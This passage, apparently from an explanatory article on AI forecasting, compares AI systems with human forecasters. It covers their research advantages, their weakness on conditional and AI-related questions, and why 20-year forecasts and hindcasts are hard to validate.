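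de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with one of the companies that build such systems, compares these to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests. Even so, he has changed his mind since 2025, when he thought the machines could not compete. He thinks their main advantage is the amount of research they can do. For one question his company's system read election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

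AI systems have been no better than humans at forecasting AI itself, and the 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem came partly from them. When the institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they also did much worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a certain party won an election, than on ordinary ones. Many long-range forecasts are conditional in this way, since a date for the singularity usually depends on whether spending continues or a new method turns up.

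Nobody can know yet how well an AI system forecasts 20 years ahead, because none has been making forecasts for that long. Hindcasts are not an easy substitute, because a model asked in 2026 to forecast the year 2020 from the evidence of 2000 has already been trained on what happened, and removing that knowledge is difficult. The human record gives no reason to assume that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting, since the most accurate participants in the 2022 tournament did not share any particular view of the long run. These systems benefit most from researching past frequencies and the latest documents, which help little in forecasting an event that has never happened for a date as distant as 2045.
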